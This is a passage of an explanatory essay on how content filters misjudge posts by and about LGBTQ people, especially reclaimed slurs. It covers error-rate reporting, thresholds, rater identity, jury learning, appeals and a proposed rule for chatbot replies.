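But real posts can exaggerate a word's effect. In this dataset, 28% of the comments about gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so the harmless comments about them may more often come from heated arguments and be hard for anyone to judge. Testers therefore need both real posts, to show whether groups of users are treated differently, and templates, to help show whether the word itself is responsible.

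### The smallest honest report

Most of the measures in this section can be calculated from four counts: how many items were harmless, how many of those the filter flagged, how many items were harmful, and how many of those it missed. A developer should publish these counts separately for LGBTQ content and for everything else. The table below gives them for the filter from the start of the section, with some invented figures for abuse.

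| | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged | Abusive posts | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About LGBTQ people | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 2,940 (3%) | 4,500 | 450 (10%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,340 (3.3%) | 5,000 | 650 (13%) |

This filter classifies about 96% of posts correctly, but the first row shows that it wrongly flags one in five harmless posts about LGBTQ people and misses two in five abusive ones.

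That row is still an average. If 100 of the 2,000 harmless posts contain a reclaimed slur and the filter flags 90 of them, its false-positive rate is 90% for those posts and about 16% for the rest. Plain identity terms, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech therefore need separate counts. Abuse with slurs and abuse without them also need separate counts.

The counts mean little unless the developer also states the threshold and the version of the filter. A company that sells scores should give the counts at several thresholds, including any it recommends. It should also say who labelled the posts, whether they knew who had written them, how many posts they disagreed about, and how many of those the filter flagged.

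Results from small samples should be reported with a margin of error. Perspective caught 7 of the 15 harmful texts in the reconstruction, so the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 21% to 73%. Even that range is too narrow if some of the texts are the same sentence with a different slur. With 1,000 harmless posts, a measured false-positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of only about 2.5 percentage points.

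If such posts make up 2% of harmless posts, a random sample would have to contain about 50,000 harmless posts to include 1,000 of them. Most testers will search by keyword instead, which finds posts with obvious words like "gay" but misses people who write about their lives without those words. A careful tester could collect most of the posts by keyword and also read a smaller random sample to see what the search missed.

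## Which remedies reduce both kinds of error

Some remedies help a filter tell abuse from harmless speech. Others only make it stricter or more lenient, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table shows the difference for two hypothetical filters, each applied to 100 posts that contain the same slur. As in the opening example, 20 of the posts are abusive and 80 are harmless.

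| Filter | Threshold | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| A | 0.7 | 20 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| B | 0.5 | 16 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| B | 0.7 | 6 of 80 | 6 of 20 |

Raising A's threshold spares 20 harmless posts but lets through six more abusive ones. Replacing A with B at the same threshold spares 24 harmless posts and lets through no extra abuse, so B is better at telling harmless posts from abusive ones. An operator who switches from A at 0.5 to B at 0.7 will see fewer wrongful flags and more missed abuse, and may wrongly conclude that B is merely more lenient. A fairer comparison sets the filters' thresholds so that they miss the same share of abuse.

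A filter can reduce both kinds of error only if it gets information it lacked or makes better use of what it has. An instruction to be more tolerant may do neither. Chance and Chang added a sentence allowing reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's policy, but much of the apparent gain came from lower scores for both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

### Training on harmless queer speech

Dixon and colleagues' rebalancing reduced both kinds of error, since it narrowed the gaps between identity terms in false positives and in false negatives. But plain identity terms are the easiest case. The f-word remains some evidence of abuse however many friendly examples a developer adds, so a classifier has to learn from the words around it, which requires both hostile and friendly examples.

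Tedeschini and Fasulo's Italian system labelled a tweet as reclaimed use of slurs for gay people, though its writer hoped the coronavirus would clear them out. The researchers suspect that some slurs rarely appeared in openly hostile posts in the training data, so the system may have learned to treat those words as signs of reclamation. This is the reverse of treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse, and on a platform it would leave abuse up.

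Harmless examples are scarce, so developers often create more. Ferrando and colleagues report that seven of the 19 MultiPRIDE teams enlarged their training data. The Challenger team produced paraphrases by translating posts into another language and back. In Spanish, its system found 77 of the 88 reclaimed posts, compared with 70 for the organisers' baseline, but it wrongly labelled 132 other posts as reclaimed, compared with 104. It seems to have applied the label more readily rather than more accurately, although the two systems may have differed in other ways.

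Paraphrases can't teach a classifier uses of a slur that don't appear in the original posts. Collecting real posts is slower than paraphrasing, and developers should get permission from people who wrote their posts for friends. Developers also have to keep collecting posts, because slang changes.

### Reading the whole post and thread

Showing moderators the rest of a post or thread could reduce both kinds of error. The other seven images of the Argentine poem showed that its author was not insulting anyone. Context can also expose abuse that looks harmless on its own, such as "What is it?" in reply to a trans woman's photo.

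The evidence for this remedy consists of individual cases. The Oversight Board notes that moderators had made a similar mistake with a carousel of images showing partially nude Indigenous women, again after seeing only one image. Such cases show that missing context causes errors, but not how many errors full context would prevent. The main tests of reclaimed slurs don't measure this because they used isolated posts.

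The Board concedes that moderators may take longer if they can see everything. A platform could limit the delay by requiring a full reading only when a slur is the sole reason for the flag. Software can read a long thread quickly, but extra text can mislead it, as Crescenzi and colleagues found when they gave their classifier similar posts as context.

Some of the context isn't in the thread. In the study by Chance and colleagues, two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting a "lemonade moment". One took it as a reference to Beyoncé, and the other thought it was nonsense.

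### Information about the author

Knowing who wrote a post should help to distinguish reclamation from abuse, but the best recent trial gives little support to using profiles for this. Judging by the error rates that Ferrando and colleagues publish for the 24 MultiPRIDE runs with and without biographies, the extra information reduced both kinds of error in three runs and neither in five. In the other 16, it reduced one and increased the other. (The errors here are missing a reclaimed use and labelling another post as reclaimed, and many of those other posts were not abusive.)

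One Spanish system, for example, found 61 of the 88 reclaimed posts when it ran without biographies but only 31 when it used them. Its wrong "reclaimed" labels also fell, from 58 to 20. Some of the 16 may still have improved, as filter B did in the example above, but checking this would require scores for each post, which the published figures don't include.

A remedy that reduces both kinds of error may still not be worth using. Adding biographies reduced both in only one Italian system, which then found 101 of 139 reclaimed posts instead of 97 and wrongly labeled 20 posts "reclaimed" instead of 32. A simpler system from the same team found 113 without biographies, also with 20 wrong labels.

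Guessing who is queer is also dangerous. Tedeschini and Fasulo prompted a language model to decide whether each user was part of the LGBT community, based partly on how the person wrote, and to answer 0 or 1. They treated these labels only as context, used them only to train their system, and reported no results for individual users. A platform that labeled its users this way would hold a list of their presumed sexualities, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand.

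Many people on a list of users classified as LGBTQ would be mislabeled. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are LGBTQ, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. It would label 45 of the 50 correctly but also label 95 of the other 950 as LGBTQ, so about two thirds of the people on the list would not be LGBTQ. In a country that imprisons gay people, being on the list could be disastrous whether or not the label is correct.

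A platform could expose people without publishing the list. Pranav and colleagues write that AI systems can harm queer users through recommendation algorithms that out them without their consent. A filter could do the same if it visibly let some people use a slur and not others, because anyone who knew the rule could work out how the platform had classified them.

Relying on what users say about themselves avoids guessing their identity but invites false claims. If a rainbow flag in a profile were enough to permit slurs, trolls would add one. It is safer to use only what users choose to reveal, preferably in the post itself, and to treat it as evidence, which hostile content can outweigh.

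### Labels from LGBTQ raters

The people who label the training data also affect both kinds of error. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), three groups of American raters judged the same 25,500 news comments. One group was LGBTQ, one was African American, and the control group was neither. Each comment got five ratings from each group.

The LGBTQ raters were slightly stricter than the control group, with about 5% higher odds of calling a comment toxic and about 10% higher odds of calling it an attack on identity. But the two groups' average ratings differed by at least a point on a four-point scale for 12.5% of the comments, and the disagreements went in both directions. All of the LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, found a comment toxic that called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour. Four of the five control raters objected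 to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", and no LGBTQ rater did. A filter trained on the control group's labels could therefore learn to allow the first comment and block the second.

Goyal and colleagues trained a toxicity model on each group's labels and measured its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 |
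| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech filters | 0.746 | 0.792 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 |

The gains on the first two tests suggest that the model is better at telling abuse from harmless text. BPSN AUC also rose for "queer" and "homosexual", and slightly for "gay", which suggests less overblocking of text with these words. The lower result on Civil Comments is harder to interpret. The raters who labelled that test set were not selected for their identity, so the model loses points wherever LGBTQ raters would label a comment differently. The model may also be worse at judging comments on other subjects. The researchers trained only one model per group, so chance could account for some of the differences.

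The LGBTQ-trained model also made odd mistakes. One comment asked how gay people could fail God by doing what comes naturally to them, which reads as a defence of gay people. The model gave it a score of 0.73, higher than the control model's 0.39.

Goyal and colleagues used news comments and chose only a third of them for mentioning LGBTQ people, so their study shows little about how LGBTQ people use reclaimed slurs among themselves. Community members disagreed widely about the reclaimed slurs in Chance and colleagues' data. Participants in Pranav and colleagues' workshop also raised the concern that hiring LGBTQ raters means paying people to read abuse aimed at their own group. To limit that exposure, Goyal and colleagues took only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6.

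### Juries for divided labels

When raters disagree, developers usually train on the majority's view. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing explicitly whose views count. Its model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. An operator specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the software fills the seats with annotators who fit, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median of their averages, so that one unusual jury doesn't decide the result.

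The researchers analysed juries designed by sixteen moderators of online communities. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mainly on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments where the decision changed and 37% of the time about the rest.

Gordon and colleagues show that their model predicted the chosen jurors' opinions better than the standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05. They don't show that the juries made fewer errors, because the changed decisions had no agreed right answer. They claim that the procedure is fairer, not that its results are, and warn that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model.

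For reclaimed slurs, a jury would show the disagreement but not resolve it. If five of twelve predicted jurors would remove a post containing the f-slur, the operator still has to set another threshold, the number of votes needed to remove it. The operator also has to choose the jurors, and a jury of gay men might allow a joke that a jury of trans women would remove. The moderators in this study could choose jurors by gender, race and politics but not by sexual orientation, the most obvious criterion here, so nobody has yet tested such a jury. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing a jury's composition so that users can object to it, which would be an advantage over a majority vote among unknown annotators.

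### Separate thresholds for different groups

Moving a single threshold always reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but setting a separate threshold for each group of posts can reduce both. In the earlier pinned AUC example, a filter scored harmless posts about gay people 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while it scored harmless posts about everyone else 0.2 and toxic ones 0.5. No single threshold separates all the toxic posts from all the harmless ones, but thresholds of 0.75 for posts about gay people and 0.35 for the others do.

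This works because the operator adds information about the post's subject, and it doesn't require knowing anything about the author. But the filter must score abusive posts about gay people higher than harmless ones. Perspective's first version did this on template sentences, but its scores for abusive and harmless comments overlapped almost completely when the comments were real, short and about gay people. A separate threshold for those comments would have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other, and raising it would have exposed gay people to more abuse.

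In the closest recent trial, HB and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language in MultiPRIDE. They reported higher F1 scores, but their system still came last in English. Separate thresholds are easy to try and can correct a consistent bias against a word, but they can't give a filter information about how someone is using it.

### Milder actions and better appeals

Besides removing a post or ignoring it, a platform could cover it with a warning that readers can click through, or ask the author to reconsider before publishing. These options don't make the filter more accurate, but they can make its mistakes less harmful.

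Suppose that removing a harmless post does 10 units of harm and covering it does 2, while leaving abuse up does 15 and covering it does 6. Correct decisions do no harm. The table gives the expected harm of each action.

| Chance that the post is abusive | Remove | Cover | Leave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 13.5 |

When a post's only suspicious feature is a slur, the chance of abuse is often intermediate, and a mild action such as a warning is then best. However, the figures for harm used here are invented, and none of the studies above tested such a policy on LGBTQ slurs. A warning also does little for someone who has already received the slur in a direct message, and a platform that covers every drag queen's jokes still marks them as shameful. Secretly limiting a post's reach is worse in one respect, because users can't appeal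 a penalty they don't know about.

Appeals let users supply information that the filter lacked. If a form lets them say "I was quoting someone who insulted me", the reviewer knows what to look for. When only part of a carousel is removed, the Oversight Board suggests telling users what is missing and letting them amend or delete the post. The workshop participants also wanted quick answers to complaints about wrong flags, which would matter to, for example, a bar that loses its account just before Pride.

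Abusers can also falsely claim an exception, so a reviewer still has to read the post. An appeal by a post's author can correct only overblocking. To reduce missed abuse as well, a platform would need an equally good appeal process for people whose reports it rejected.

### A stricter rule for a chatbot's own words

A chatbot can reasonably follow a stricter rule than its users. It is not gay or trans, so it can't reclaim a slur as a member of the group, and it shares no history with readers that would show them it rejects the contempt behind the word. Restricting a chatbot also does less harm than deleting users' posts, because a lesbian whose post is deleted loses something she wanted to say, but if a chatbot declines to call her a slur, she can still use the word herself.

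This argument covers only slurs that the chatbot applies to people in its own voice. It doesn't justify refusing to read a message that contains the f-slur, or refusing to quote the word, translate it or explain its history. In those cases the chatbot is helping someone understand other people's words. A developer that uses one guard model for both users' messages and the chatbot's replies needs a separate policy for each, because a rule written for the replies would block harmless messages.

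If a gay user asks a chatbot in private to banter with him as his friends do, slurs included, a fair compromise seems to be for the chatbot to keep up the banter without using the slurs. His consent removes most of the danger of insult. But insular reclamation normally excludes outsiders, and the chatbot can't check who is asking. A harasser could make the same request and publish the result.

The line between a chatbot's words and a user's is less clear when the chatbot drafts a post that the user will publish under her own name. Once she publishes it, the words are hers and the rule for users' posts should apply. If she writes a slur herself, the chatbot should be able to edit her text without removing the slur. This follows the distinction OpenAI already draws between writing new text and transforming text that a user supplies.

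### Should the rule depend on the speaker?

Some people want a slur to be either allowed for everyone or banned for everyone. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A fair rule treats the same act in the same way, whoever performs it.
2. Publishing a slur to strangers is the same act whoever does it, since strangers can't tell who is speaking or what the speaker means.
3. A fair rule therefore can't allow a slur from some people and forbid it from others.

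Their opponents accept the principle but describe the acts differently:

1. A fair rule treats the same act in the same way, whoever performs it.
2. What people do with a slur depends partly on their relationship to the group. A man who shouts the f-word at a gay couple degrades them, and one of the couple who jokes about it afterwards does not.
3. A rule that removes both men's words therefore treats different acts as the same, and it silences someone it was meant to protect.

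The case for a uniform ban is strongest when LGBTQ people make it. In the Italian survey by Marra and colleagues, about nine of the 132 LGBT+ respondents said that no one could legitimately reclaim these slurs. A gay man who last heard the f-slur while someone was beating him may not care that the stranger posting it is gay too, and he had no say when others decided that "we" had reclaimed the word. A uniform ban also spares the platform from deciding who is gay and from making the inconsistent guesses about intent that Meta fears.

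The best argument against such a ban is that it would stop reclamation before it could succeed. In 1990, it would have suppressed "Queers Read This", and "queer" might still be mainly an insult. A digital rights organisation and a civil society group told the Oversight Board that the slurs in the Argentine poem are "pillars of political identity" for LGBTQ people. The annotators in Chance and colleagues' study were generally less inclined to report an f-word post if they assumed that a member of the group had written it, but they tended to treat derogatory posts alike whoever the author was.

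Strangers can sometimes tell what a speaker means, contrary to the argument for a uniform ban. Anyone watching the Berlin video could see that the speaker was using the slur for themselves. But giving LGBTQ people a general licence would go too far, because they can abuse one another too.

A better rule would forbid everyone from attacking people with slurs, but allow everyone to quote, condemn or discuss slurs. It would also allow people to use a slur for themselves or affectionately among friends. The poster's identity would count as evidence of how a slur was used, but would not by itself make the use acceptable. This treats people equally while recognizing that the same word can be used for different purposes.

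The rule is hardest to apply when a post calls someone the f-word and nothing shows whether the two people are friends. The person addressed usually knows, so their complaint should count for more than a hundred reports from uninvolved people. Platforms could also let readers hide the word in their own feeds. That would spare the man who was beaten from seeing it without removing anyone's post, but it would not help someone who is being abused in front of others.
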